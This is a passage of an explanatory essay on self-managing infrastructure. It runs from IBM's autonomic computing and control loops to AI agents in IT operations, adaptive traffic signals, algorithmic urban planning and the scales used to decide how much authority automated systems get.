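# Self-managing infrastructure in transport, finance and cities: how systems run and repair themselves, and how people oversee them

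## What it means for infrastructure to run and repair itself

Self-managing infrastructure is equipment and software that monitors its own condition, corrects faults and adjusts its operation with little or no human action. For example, cloud services replace failed machines, some traffic signals retime themselves as queues grow, and payment systems can switch to a second data centre when the main one goes down. Self-regulating devices are centuries old, but the idea that a whole computing system should manage itself is much newer. IBM named it autonomic computing in 2001, and engineers still use much of the vocabulary its programme introduced. In that vocabulary, a self-managing system monitors itself and changes its own configuration or operation to meet goals people have set.

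### One lost server

Suppose a web shop runs on ten servers and receives 1,000 requests a second. A load balancer (a program that shares out incoming traffic) divides the requests evenly, so each server handles 100 a second. Each server can handle at most 125. A monitoring program sends every server a test request every five seconds and treats a server as dead after three unanswered tests in a row.

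At midday one server's power supply burns out. The load balancer keeps sending that server a tenth of the traffic for up to 15 seconds, and as many as 1,500 requests fail. After the third test goes unanswered, the program takes the machine out of service, compares the nine working servers with the ten that the operators asked for, and starts a replacement from a stored template. Meanwhile the other nine each handle about 111 requests a second, which is more than the usual 100 but within their limit.

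Two minutes later the replacement is running. Before it gets any customers, the program sends it a test order and checks the reply. If the reply is correct, the machine goes into service. If not, the program discards the machine and tries again, and after several failures it alerts an engineer. Without the test, there would be a record that the machine had been replaced but no evidence that the replacement worked.

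Engineers call this cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and acting a control loop. Much automation lacks most of these steps. For example, the shop's operators could set a timer to restart every server at three in the morning. This is fixed automation, because the timer measures nothing and will restart a server even if it is healthy and a sale is in progress.

A thermostat does measure something, and the shop could have a similar rule that adds a server when the average load passes 110 requests a second and removes one when it drops below 70. This is self-regulation, which keeps one quantity within a range through a response that somebody chose beforehand. On its own, the rule would not have detected the burnt-out power supply, because with the dead machine still in the pool, the other nine would each have kept receiving 100 requests a second and their load reading would not have changed.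 Replacing the dead machine took self-repair, which requires a way to identify a fault and restore what the fault took away.

Now suppose the operators specify only that 95 percent of pages must load within two seconds, as cheaply as possible. The system might meet that goal by starting a new server, renting capacity in another city, or switching off product recommendations so that each page needs less work. Nobody has written down which action should follow which event, so the system has to choose a plan, and its operators have to accept plans they did not foresee.

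### IBM's case in 2001

IBM first argued for self-managing systems as a response to a shortage of skilled workers. Paul Horn, the company's head of research, presented the idea in a speech at Harvard in March 2001, and IBM's *autonomic computing*, a manifesto published that October, made the case at length. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code. Hundreds of thousands of computing jobs in the United States were unfilled, and IBM expected demand for skilled workers to more than double within six years. It also cited estimates that connecting a billion people and millions of businesses would take over 200 million such workers, close to the country's whole population.

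IBM had the telephone exchange in mind as a precedent. In the 1920s the Bell System introduced automatic switching, which let it meet the demand for telephones without running out of switchboard operators. Computing is somewhat harder to automate than this comparison suggests, because administrators spend a good part of their day working out what needs to be done, whereas connecting a call is a single well-defined task that is repeated.

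IBM's second argument in the manifesto was that interconnected systems would need decisions faster than any person could make them, even if there were enough skilled people. Spacecraft are a clear example. In *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, Huebscher and McCann (2008) write that NASA is interested in the field because commands take so long to reach a deep-space probe that it must make some critical decisions without waiting for Earth.

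In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, IBM managers Ganek and Corbi (2003) reported estimates that companies spent a third to a half of their computing budgets preventing crashes or recovering from them, and that operator error caused about 40 percent of outages. They blamed those errors on the complexity of the systems and the pressure to decide within seconds, rather than on poor training. These figures deserve some caution because IBM stood to sell the remedy and got many of them second-hand. For example, the claim that every dollar spent on storage brings nine dollars in management costs comes from an executive at another company, who called it "the commonly used number".

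IBM also admitted that engineers would have to build more complex systems to make computing simpler for administrators. The complexity moves into the management software, which can also fail.

### The nervous system and the four properties

The word "autonomic" comes from the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, digestion, the size of the pupils and body temperature without conscious effort. A person running for a train does not calculate how much faster to breathe. Similarly, IBM wanted administrators to say what they wanted done and let the system work out how. It also learned from the body that self-management has to cover the whole system, because a faster heartbeat with no matching change in breathing and blood pressure would be disastrous. Likewise, a storage system that manages itself is of limited use if the databases relying on it have become unmanageable.

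The analogy with the body doesn't extend to goals, because nobody chooses to keep a healthy body at 98.6°F. People decide how quickly a web page should load and how much to pay for that speed, and they may decide differently next year.

In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Kephart and Chess of IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center turned the manifesto into a research programme. The article organises self-management under four properties that IBM often cited.

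Self-configuration means that components install themselves and fit in with the rest of the system according to high-level policies, which state what people want but not how to achieve it. A new component registers itself and its abilities, and the others adjust. Self-optimisation means that the system continually looks for ways to improve performance or lower cost. Large database systems had hundreds of settings that few people knew how to tune, and tuning one subsystem could disrupt the others unexpectedly.

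A self-healing system detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults in hardware and software. Ganek and Corbi break this into steps: find the failed component, isolate it, take it off line, fix or replace it, and return it to service without disturbing the applications that depend on it. Huebscher and McCann add that the repair should not do further harm, such as introducing new bugs or losing vital settings. Kephart and Chess define self-protection, the remaining property, in two senses: the system defends itself as a whole against attacks and against spreading failures that self-healing has not contained, and it uses early warnings to prevent problems.

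The founding article's example of self-healing is an upgrade to an accounting system that adds five new software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system immediately reverts to its old version. A diagnostic component then combines the log files with a map of which modules depend on which, and infers that only one of the three is at fault. It sends a report to a software developer, who fixes the module, so even in the founding article a person still repairs the code.

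Researchers never quite settled how many of the four properties a system needs to count as self-managing. Routing software and database optimisers had been making choices without human help for years. Huebscher and McCann describe a field moving towards two tests. The system's choices should change with current conditions while it runs, and it should show more than one of the four properties. By that standard, the web shop's load rule does not qualify alone, but it begins to when combined with the replacement of dead servers.

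### The parts of the loop

In April 2003 IBM announced an architectural blueprint, a set of guidelines meant to let products from different suppliers work together in self-managing systems. Its central component, the autonomic manager, runs a control loop over a resource such as a server, a database or a whole network. The manager gets information through sensors and makes changes through effectors, which are the commands or settings the resource accepts.

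*The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a set of slides from IBM's programme, shows what passes between the parts. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to the lost server.

| Part | What it needs | What it passes on | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Readings from sensors | A symptom | Three unanswered tests: one server is dead |
| Analyse | The symptom and the goal | A request for a change | Nine servers run and the goal is ten, so add one |
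| Plan | The request and the known ways to meet it | A plan | Start a machine from the template, test it, bring it into service |
| Execute | The plan and working effectors | Commands to the resource | The program carries out the plan |
| Knowledge | Policies from people, records from the loop | Policies, known symptoms, a model of the system | "Ten servers", the template, the three-test rule |

Each part can work correctly and still produce a bad result if another part gives it bad information. Monitoring produces only numbers until stored knowledge defines which ones count as symptoms, and analysis needs a stated goal to compare those symptoms with. If the stored template is a month out of date, the loop will detect the dead server, plan and act as designed, and put a machine with last month's prices into service. A test order that checks only for a reply will not catch the old prices.

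Telford gives an example of a very small policy for one type of server. The loop monitors for a report that an application has stopped (the trigger), checks whether a certain service is running (the condition) and, if it is, restarts the application (the decision). The policy also has a business value, a number for use in economic trade-offs.

Managers can also manage other managers. In another of Telford's examples, one manager has the goal of keeping 95 percent of certain data reads under 10 milliseconds between eight in the morning and eight in the evening. Other managers have goals for recovery, such as restoring storage within 15 minutes, and for backup, such as copying a log every five minutes. The managers turn a high-level goal into more specific goals, and eventually into commands to particular devices. The 2008 paper *Distributed Control Loop Patterns* treats several loops as necessary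 for any application spread over many machines, and its summary of the architecture repeats the same four phases for each loop.

The loop can also act before a problem occurs. IBM (2004) presented a design for web servers that face sudden surges of visitors, which can overload them within minutes. A forecaster does the analysis, a performance model does the planning, and a controller carries out the changes. A display shows predicted traffic alongside actual traffic, and the number of servers requested alongside the number active.

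How much planning takes place depends on the kind of policy people write. Huebscher and McCann distinguish rules that tie an event and a condition to an action from policies that state a goal. Their example of a rule adds web servers when response times exceed two seconds and spare machines exist. Such rules are easy to read individually, but they can conflict. If the web servers and the application servers behind them both need spare machines and there aren't enough for both, somebody has to write another rule to allocate them, and the conflict may not show until the system is running.

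A goal policy specifies only the desired result, such as a response time under two seconds, and the manager has to work out how to achieve it. This takes more computation. The policy also classes every state of the system as either acceptable or unacceptable, so when the system can't reach an acceptable state, the manager has no basis for choosing among the unacceptable ones. A utility function provides that basis by giving each state a value, but people then have to agree on the values.

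### Why the original vision went unfulfilled

Nine years after the manifesto, Dobson, Sterritt and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Fulfilling the Vision of Autonomic Computing* that research had produced many impressive achievements but had not fulfilled the original vision. They thought the field lacked a comprehensive approach to systems engineering. It had many self-managing parts but no dependable way to combine them into a self-managing whole, a danger IBM had pointed out when it compared computing systems to the body's control of heartbeat and breathing.

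The early papers partly explain the result. One obstacle was the lack of common standards. A typical company owned routers, databases and servers from several suppliers, each with its own management tools, and Ganek and Corbi noted in 2003 that no accepted standard existed even for sensors and effectors. In addition, according to Telford in 2004, most customers were still adjusting settings by hand or running scripts, rather than stating goals and leaving the rest to the system.

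Better standards would not have removed the other obstacles. Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones, so some behaviour first appears when customers are using the system. They also noted that most of what researchers knew about machine learning assumed one learner in a fairly stable environment. In an autonomic system, each component adapts to surroundings made up largely of other adapting components, and nothing guarantees that their behaviour will stabilise. Two managers can each improve the part they control and together cause an oscillation that neither would cause alone. I find this explanation the most persuasive because it applies even when every part works as its designers intended.

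### What AI agents add

The older designs handled unfamiliar faults poorly. Telford describes the knowledge base behind IBM's diagnostic tools as a file of symptoms, text patterns to match against logs, and the solution for each. IBM also had to translate the logs of different products into one common format so that the patterns could be matched. A fault that nobody had entered in the file went to a person.

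An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to inspect and change a running system. It can interpret raw logs and propose a plan that nobody has written in advance. Suppose every replacement server in the web shop fails its test order. The older loop discards one machine after another and finally alerts an engineer. An agent could search the error messages, find that a security certificate expired at noon, and propose renewing it. But an agent is less predictable than a restart rule, which an engineer can read before switching it on, because nobody can list beforehand everything the agent might try.

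In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a group of agents manage Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop built from small cooperating services. The agents detected and resolved faults, and the researchers reported significant progress towards the third of the five levels of autonomy they had defined, but the shop had no real customers. Later work covers a wider range of tasks. *ITBench*, a benchmark that IBM researchers released in 2025, tests agents on diagnosing faults in running systems, security compliance and cost management.

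An agent mostly strengthens the loop's analysis and planning. It still needs monitoring that captures the relevant facts, working effectors, and a goal set from outside.

### How far the description fits

Cloud services fit best. In its 2001 manifesto, IBM imagined what is recognisably a cloud company, a provider that would sell computing as a utility to thousands of customers, balance their workloads across its machines and automate over 95 percent of systems administration. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, works much like the web shop's loop. An operator specifies how many copies of a program should run, and Kubernetes starts or stops copies until the count matches. It does not repair the program itself, so if every copy crashes on the same faulty line of code, Kubernetes keeps restarting them, at lengthening intervals, until a developer fixes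 the code.

Transport systems vary in how well they fit this description. Adaptive traffic signals regulate themselves by detecting vehicles and lengthening or shortening the green phases. A robotaxi does more planning than most cloud software, since it works out a path through traffic to the passenger's chosen destination, but it can repair very little. If a sensor fails, the car may be able to rely on another one, or it can enter a safe state, usually by stopping, and a technician then has to deal with the fault. Cloud software can start a fresh server in minutes because the spare hardware is already installed, but a car carries no comparable stock of spare parts.

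Financial systems repair their computers much as cloud services do, and many keep a second site ready for failover, the switch from a failed component to a backup. Their market safeguards are simpler by design. When prices fall by a published amount, an exchange halts trading for a published period. Because the response is fixed in advance, traders can plan around it. Repair is also more limited in finance than in an online shop. Restarting a faulty trading program does not reverse the trades it has already made, because other people now own the shares.

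City planning fits the self-managing loop least well. Sensors and models can do some of the monitoring and analysis, and individual services such as pumps and street lighting can run their own loops. But the plan itself has to get through councils, budgets and public objections, and it takes years to carry out. A city cannot test a new rail line briefly and then reverse the change. Residents also disagree about what the city is for, so there is no settled goal to guide the loop's analysis.

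### People still set the goals

Systems can therefore be self-managing to different degrees, and one system can automate some functions more than others. Kephart and Chess expected automation first to collect information for administrators, later to advise them, and only then to make and carry out lower-level decisions. Ganek and Corbi described a similar scale of five levels, from manual to autonomic. The web shop's system might replace failed servers automatically, recommend a larger database, and leave every software upgrade to staff.

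At the top of that scale, people still supply the policies. Kephart and Chess wrote that self-management would greatly reduce human errors but also greatly magnify the effects of any error people made in specifying goals. Such errors would be hard to trace because a policy acts on the system indirectly. They wanted systems to put implausible or dangerous goals through extra validation, and they warned that an attacker who altered a policy would gain far more leverage than in a system that people run by hand.

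If the web shop's operator mistypes the goal of 10 servers as 1, the loop shuts down nine of the ten that are running. The remaining server can handle 125 requests a second but receives 1,000. If an engineer sees the outage and restarts the other nine by hand, the loop will keep shutting them down until somebody corrects the goal.

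## Choosing what a city's systems should optimise

Residents disagree about what a city's systems should optimise, and this is harder for its government to resolve than a mistyped goal, which is plainly an error once somebody finds it. Some residents want shorter drives, while others want punctual buses or more time to cross the road, and a junction cannot give everyone a green light at once. The software that times the signals needs a quantity to improve, so somebody has to write a formula that settles the disagreement, at least for a while.

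### How an adaptive signal chooses its green times

A fixed-time signal repeats one plan whether or not anyone is waiting. An actuated signal uses detectors at the junction to lengthen or end a green light, within preset limits, as vehicles arrive. An adaptive signal detects vehicles while they are still some distance away, predicts the queues they will form, sets green times to suit, and repeats the process with new readings.

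SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique), which British engineers developed in the 1970s, is an established method for adjusting traffic lights to traffic. It is named after the three settings it adjusts. The split divides green time among the approaches to a junction. The cycle is the length of one full round of greens. The offset is the delay between a green at one junction and the green at the next, and a good offset lets a group of cars pass through several junctions without stopping. Detectors upstream of each stop line send data to a central computer, which predicts the queue and adjusts the timings in many small steps, testing whether changing the lights a few seconds earlier or later would reduce delay.

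Surtrac controls traffic signals with a small computer in the cabinet beside each one, and has no central computer. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) describe in *SURTRAC* how they installed it at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Cameras count the vehicles leaving each junction, which gives the next junction early warning, and other cameras watch the stop lines. The computer at each junction groups the vehicles into clusters, which are queues or moving platoons, and treats the junction as a machine that processes one cluster at a time. It searches for the order that causes the least total delay. Clusters on the same road must keep their sequence, which greatly reduces the number of orders it has to consider.

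Suppose three cars are waiting on a side street while a platoon of twelve is eight seconds away on the main road. If the three can clear the junction in time, the best schedule lets them go first, and nobody in the platoon has to brake. If they need longer, holding them until the platoon has passed may cause less delay overall.

In the Pittsburgh pilot, each computer planned 120 seconds ahead and could revise its schedule every second. The ordinary signal controller still enforced minimum and maximum green times and safe changeovers. Each computer also sent its neighbours a forecast of the vehicles it was about to release. This helps green corridors form along busy routes, but every junction is then adapting to others that are adapting to it. Kephart and Chess thought such a system might never stabilise. Smith and colleagues call the resulting oscillation "nervousness" and added a mechanism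 to control it. Another mechanism changes the lights early when a short street is about to fill up and block the junction behind it.

### Planning for a crash

Signals that respond to measured traffic do less well when the road changes. If a crash blocks the road just beyond a junction, for example, a signal following a simple rule gives the growing queue more green time, even though the cars have nowhere to go.

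*Self-Management in Urban Traffic Control* (Jimoh and McCluskey, 2016) proposes automated planning for such cases. A planning program is given the current state of the network, a goal, and the available actions with their effects, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. After the crash it might hold traffic two junctions back, lengthen the greens along a detour, and restore the normal timings once the road reopens. The paper reports only preliminary tests of plan generation, which are weak evidence of how the method would perform on real streets. Exceptional conditions are still a weak point for deployed systems too. *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a case study from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, lists them among the remaining limitations of signals that otherwise switch between several control methods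 during the day.

A detour also makes it harder to leave the goal vague, because somebody's street has to take the diverted cars.

### Who gets the next ten seconds

At a hypothetical junction, ten cars with one person in each are waiting on one approach, and a bus with 40 people is waiting on the other. Only one approach can have the next ten seconds of green, so the people on the other wait ten seconds longer.

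| Who goes first | Vehicle-seconds of waiting avoided | Person-seconds of waiting avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cars | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| One bus | 1 × 10 = 10 | 40 × 10 = 400 |

With the same detectors, forecast and search method, the cars get the green if the formula counts vehicles (100 to 10), but the bus gets it if the formula counts people (400 to 100). Even when the formula counts people, the bus needs more than ten on board to get the green. A nearly empty bus late at night would therefore wait for the cars, and a council that wanted reliable night buses would have to give them extra weight.

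The right formula depends on whether the city wants to encourage bus travel, and on how much it cares about passengers further along the route who will also be late. Traffic measurements cannot settle these questions. They are political decisions, even when an engineer makes them by entering a weight in a settings file.

A city can also make these choices by default. In the Pittsburgh pilot, Surtrac minimised delays to vehicles, which cameras can count, and it counted a full bus as one vehicle. Smith and colleagues listed bus priority and better service for pedestrians among the improvements still under way. Push buttons at crossings have a similar limitation, because they register that somebody is waiting but not how many people are.

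Some transit agencies change the priority on purpose. METRO Magazine describes a four-month pilot on a SamTrans bus route in East Palo Alto, California, that cut delays at junctions by 45 percent northbound and 19 percent southbound. Total bus travel times fell less, by 18 and 7 percent, because buses also spend time at stops and between junctions. To find out whether travellers as a whole gained, the city would also need to know, in the same unit, how long pedestrians and people in cars were delayed.

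### What the field tests measured

Smith and colleagues tested Surtrac by driving the 12 busiest routes across its nine junctions. They recorded 12 runs in March 2012 under the old signals, then another 12 in June under Surtrac, spread over four periods of the day. Average travel time fell by 26 percent, waiting time by 41 percent and estimated emissions by 21 percent. Speeds rose by 34 percent, which is consistent with the fall in travel time, since a trip at that higher speed takes about 25 percent less time.

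The developers measured the results themselves, without a comparison group of similar junctions that kept the old signals. Weather, roadworks or anything else that differed between March and June could therefore explain part of the improvement. Traffic volume could not, because it was about 5 percent higher in June. Under the old signals, eight of the junctions had fairly recent timing plans, but the one at the centre of the neighbourhood ran a single plan with no coordination. Connecting it to the others may have produced some of the benefit, and a simpler system could have done that too.

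At midday, 11 of the 12 routes improved on every measure, but only eight improved in each of the other three periods. The overall figures weight each route by its traffic, so a longer wait on a quiet street barely affects them. The evaluation therefore gives more weight to busy roads, as the signals already did. The US Department of Transportation says Surtrac has since grown to 50 junctions and cites a 40 percent cut in waiting, but that figure comes from the pilot and is not a second measurement.

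Google's Green Light needs no new equipment at the junction. It models traffic from Google Maps driving data and recommends changes to a city's existing signal plans. Google gives early figures of up to 30 percent fewer stops and up to 10 percent lower emissions. According to the notes to Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the company compared traffic before and after the changes in tests during 2022 and 2023, and estimated the emissions with a model. Again the developer measured its own system, and a before-and-after comparison does not show what would have happened without the change. The figures are also maximums. If one junction in ten had 30 percent fewer stops and the other nine stayed the same, the claim would be true, but the average improvement would be 3 percent.

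The evidence for City Brain, the platform that Alibaba built for Hangzhou, is thinner. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports a 15.3 percent rise in average speed on roads where the system controlled the lights, but gives no comparison group. That rise would shorten a trip by about 13 percent. A city official in the same article says travel time was halved, so he was presumably talking about a particular route. For Beijing, ITU reports that speeds rose by 15.6 percent and travel times fell by 32.5 percent, but the two figures cannot describe the same trips averaged in the same way.

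In an often-repeated City Brain story, an ambulance passed through 21 traffic lights in about 14 minutes instead of nearly half an hour (China Daily, *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'*, 2018). This single staged test shows that the city can clear a path for one vehicle, but not how often it does so or how long everyone else waits. In *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, Guo and Leong (2025) find better traffic flow in the pilot corridors and much shorter emergency response times, along with unresolved problems of data governance and public trust.

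A city could get better evidence cheaply by switching an adaptive system on and off in alternate weeks, measuring the surrounding streets as well as the controlled ones, and paying somebody other than the supplier to do the analysis. It could also publish the results separately for each approach and each kind of traveller, because an average can improve while some people wait longer. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025), for example, reports a 14.4 percent rise in average speed after Shanghai lengthened the east-west green and shortened the south-north green at one junction, a change that could have made south-north drivers wait longer.

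### Which systems act and which only advise

News reports often put all these systems under the same heading of AI traffic management, although they have very different powers.

| City and system | Reported extent | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, Surtrac | 50 junctions | Sets green times itself, as often as once a second |
| Boston, Green Light | 114 junctions | Recommends new timings, which city engineers can put in place |
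| Hangzhou, City Brain | 128 junctions | Adjusts the lights in response to live traffic |
| Shanghai, IDPS 2.0 | 33,000 junctions | Monitors traffic, sends congestion alerts and diagnoses common problems |

The Boston figure comes from Google (2025), which also reports that Green Light was by then live in 18 cities and that engineers can apply a recommendation in as little as five minutes. Shanghai has the largest number in the table, and the service described across its whole network is mainly monitoring and advice. The city also has a simulation module for testing ways to reduce congestion before it adopts them.

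All four systems deal with traffic. None sets a budget, approves a building or decides where a school should go, so none is evidence that AI runs a city. Anyone judging that claim can ask which equipment the software controls directly, at how many sites, and who has to approve changes.

An advisory system lets an engineer reject a bad recommendation, but the engineer still has difficulty judging the objective behind it. If Green Light recommends new signal timings because they reduce stops for drivers, an engineer can enter them in five minutes but probably can't find out in that time how they affect people waiting to cross.

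### From signals to street plans

Planning works on a much longer timescale, and so far software mostly proposes changes. One common tool is the digital twin, a computer model of a real place that is kept up to date with sensor data. Planners can use it to test a change before making it in the real place. A city's twin might combine models of its roads, buildings and water pipes with current readings from each.

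iMOVE Australia's *AI Optimisation for Corridor Performance* (2026) used traffic simulations to test changes to signal timings and speed limits, as well as partial and full road closures. Fully actuated signals handled congestion better than fixed-time ones, particularly at peak hours. Local changes also had complicated effects elsewhere in the network, which a planner looking only at the altered junction would have missed. Simulation can show planners these effects, but not whether a faster main road is worth a noisier side street.

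Reinforcement learning goes a step further and produces the plan. In this method a program tries many options, receives a score called a reward for each result, and gradually learns to make choices that score well. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, applied it to neighbourhoods of a few square kilometres. Their model receives a map of plots, roads and junctions and places one land use at a time in a fixed order, starting with hospitals and schools. It chooses only the location, while written rules determine the shape and size of each plot. After it has placed everything, it receives this reward:

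Reward = α × Service + Ecology

Service measures how many kinds of facility, such as schools, shops and offices, residents can reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. Ecology measures the coverage of parks and green space. α (alpha) sets how much service counts relative to ecology. A second stage lays out roads, with a reward for a dense, connected network.

The researchers produced two contrasting plans for one neighbourhood by changing α and the required numbers of facilities and parks. The plan that favoured services scored 0.71 for service and 0.60 for ecology. The green plan scored 0.43 and 0.89. Putting these published scores back into the formula shows how much depends on α:

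| Value of α | Service plan | Green plan | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.11 | Green |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.32 | Green, barely |
| 2 | 2.02 | 1.75 | Service |

The ranking changes at an α of about 1.04. The neighbourhood is the same on either side of that value, and computation cannot determine which side a city should choose.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their model with eight experienced planners, who received the same starting conditions and requirements for two neighbourhoods in Beijing. No planner's layout beat the model's on either service or ecology without scoring lower on the other. In one neighbourhood, the model scored 13.6 percent higher than the best planner for service and 15.4 percent higher for ecology. It produced a layout in less than a second, after about two days of training, while the planners took 50 to 100 minutes. However, the model had been trained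 on these same two measures in over a million trial plans. When 100 designers compared ten pairs of plans without knowing who had made them, they had no clear preference in most pairs but strongly preferred the model's plan in a few. This suggests a smaller advantage than the scores do, but it shows that the layouts looked reasonable to professionals.

Most of the experiments left out land ownership, public rights of way, segregation, gentrification and hundreds of practical rules, such as making a school plot wide enough for a playground. The researchers argue that their method can include such rules by blocking forbidden choices. This is convincing for the playground but less so for gentrification, because a list of forbidden plots cannot settle how many poorer tenants a new park may price out.

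### What the newer planning systems add

Later systems have longer formulas. *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores plans on five equally weighted parts: service, ecology, economy, equity and satisfaction. The equity score depends on the difference in distance between the homes farthest from and nearest to a school or hospital, and a smaller difference earns a higher score. A plan that put every home equally far from a hospital would get a perfect equity score for that facility, even if the distance were several kilometres. The plan would lose points for service, but a resident who saw only the high equity score could easily be misled.

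To measure satisfaction, a language model plays the parts of residents, developers and the government and rates each plan. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) classes similar work as participatory rather than centralised planning. Simulated residents may help a planner notice an objection early, but they cannot vote or report a problem on their street that is missing from the data.

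Yong and colleagues report total scores 27 to 45 percent above those of human planners in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. The human "plan" was the existing neighbourhood, built over decades with other goals. Assigning land uses at random also outscored it in all three cities. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence about human planners' skill, and the gap may have more to do with what the formula omits.

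The most recent of these systems, *CityPlanner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives a language model agent a folder with map data, a list of possible sites, the constraints and a scoring program. The agent writes a plan, runs the program, reads the errors and the score, and revises the plan. When another language model could run the program and make corrections, more than 95 percent of its plans met the constraints, compared with fewer than 30 percent when it planned through text alone.

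The CityPlanner agent had the best average score in eight of nine settings, which covered land use, new roads and charging stations in Chinese cities. Its lead over older search methods was often tiny, such as 0.459 to 0.456 on medium-sized land-use problems. The exception was small road problems, where an older method scored 0.717 and CityPlanner scored 0.609. CityPlanner's main advantage is probably flexibility, because engineers have to redesign the search methods for each new kind of task. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with human planners.

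Evidence is mixed on whether language models know enough about planning. The 2025 survey cites an earlier benchmark as showing that they understand regulations well. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, reached a less favourable conclusion after testing 25 models with automatic scoring and a panel of experts. The models did well at broad analysis and at combining ideas from several fields, but were unreliable on local rules and conflicts between values. Their handling of local rules may improve as models get better or gain better access to local documents. Resolving conflicts between values depends less on ability, since competent planners can also disagree about whether to widen a road or keep a row of shops.

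### The case for writing the goal down

The simplest argument for optimisation is speed. A planner who can generate a layout in a second can show a public meeting twenty alternatives instead of two. Software also applies the same criteria to every neighbourhood, whereas a planning office may respond faster to residents who know how to complain. Optimisation suits some problems particularly well, such as drawing school catchment areas. *Deep reinforcement learning for spatial resource allocation* (2026) tested a method for this on data from two American districts. The method shortened the distance between pupils and schools while using the schools more evenly. Most parents would accept both aims, even if some cared more about keeping a child with their friends.

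A formula also makes trade-offs explicit. CityPlanner's land-use task gives a weight of 0.6 to matching the required mix of land uses and 0.3 to residents' access to services, with a penalty of 0.2 for cost. A resident can object that access deserves more than half the weight of the required mix. A planner may have a similar preference by intuition, but it is much harder to object to a preference that nobody has written down.

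### Interests outside the formula

The usual objection to optimisation is that it neglects whatever it does not measure. Adding measurements helps, but each has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues used only public map data, without demographic profiles or land-ownership records. This protects privacy, but their score therefore cannot distinguish a road that displaces a few wealthy owners from one that displaces many poor tenants.

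Another objection is that an improvement may only move the problem elsewhere. Every route in the Surtrac evaluation ran through the pilot site, so the test could not have detected extra queues a kilometre away. The Australian simulations give a general reason to look for such effects. A city can address this fairly directly by measuring traffic beyond the controlled area and including the surrounding streets in the system's objective.

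The most serious objection is that residents have too little say. Deng and colleagues argue that a planning decision gets part of its legitimacy from the public deliberation behind it, so a good result is not enough. Residents can attend a hearing about a road closure, but they have no comparable chance to object when a signal shortens their street's green light by four seconds, and most of them will never know it happened.

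Publishing the objective is a necessary first step, but a list of weights means little to most people. A more useful document would show how changing the weights affects which plan is chosen and which streets end up worse off. In the Beijing neighbourhood, for example, residents could learn that the choice between the service plan and the green plan depended on whether α was above or below 1.04.

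Hard constraints protect interests that a weighted sum might sacrifice. If one pedestrian counts as much as three drivers, the pedestrian still has to wait when there are four drivers, as there nearly always are on a busy road. A rule that nobody waits more than 90 seconds to cross holds however many cars arrive. Signal controllers already enforce minimum and maximum green times in this way. Too many constraints would leave the software nothing to optimise, and somebody still has to choose the 90 seconds, but people can understand and argue about a maximum wait more easily than a weight.

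Review dates help a city catch goals that have gone out of date. In the neighbourhood used for the Pittsburgh pilot, ten years of redevelopment, including the conversion of a one-way ring road to two-way traffic, had drastically changed the traffic. A formula written for the old streets could have become unsuitable without any fault in the software. A council could approve the weights for two years, require separate figures for drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians, and vote again before renewing the weights. Residents would then have a regular chance to object, whatever the city's legal duties. The council would also need a workable alternative in case it voted against renewal. In Pittsburgh, Surtrac's installers kept its settings separate from the original ones in each controller, so a junction could easily return to its old timings.

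## Deciding what the system may do without asking

Surtrac changes Pittsburgh's traffic lights without human approval, while Green Light leaves every change to a city engineer. The two differ in authority, meaning what the software may do before a person agrees to it. Authority should be decided separately for each kind of action, because one system may take dozens of actions that need different levels of oversight. The web shop's operators, for example, can let their software replace a failed server at any hour but forbid it to delete customer records.

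### Deciding and doing are separate

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to break this question down. It divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Within one system, designers can automate each function to a different degree, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

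Suppose the disk behind the web shop's database is filling up. Software measures the free space (acquisition) and forecasts that the disk will be full in six hours (analysis). It then lists three remedies, an engineer picks one (selection), and the software applies it (action). Here the software does nearly all the work, but the engineer makes the decision. In another shop, the software might choose the remedy and print the commands for an engineer to type in. The engineer may then contribute only the typing, even though this arrangement looks more manual.

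Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effect on the people who work with it, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. They start with people because automation changes the work left to them, and supervisors who rarely act can lose attention and skill.

### Metro grades and telecom levels

Two industries have turned this idea into numbered scales. Metro railways use grades of automation from 0 to 4, which the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, sets out in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). At grade 1, technical systems ensure a safe route and keep trains apart while a person drives. At grade 2, they also ensure a safe speed. At grade 3, they also monitor the track for obstacles and people, though staff on board may still look after the doors. A grade 4 train runs with no staff on board,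 and the system, staff in a control centre, or both handle emergencies.

Mobile networks use autonomy levels from 0 to 5. *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, published by 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, assigns five kinds of task at each level to people, the system, or both together. The last kind, intent handling, means translating what an operator or customer wants into detailed instructions and checking whether the network has delivered it.

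| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
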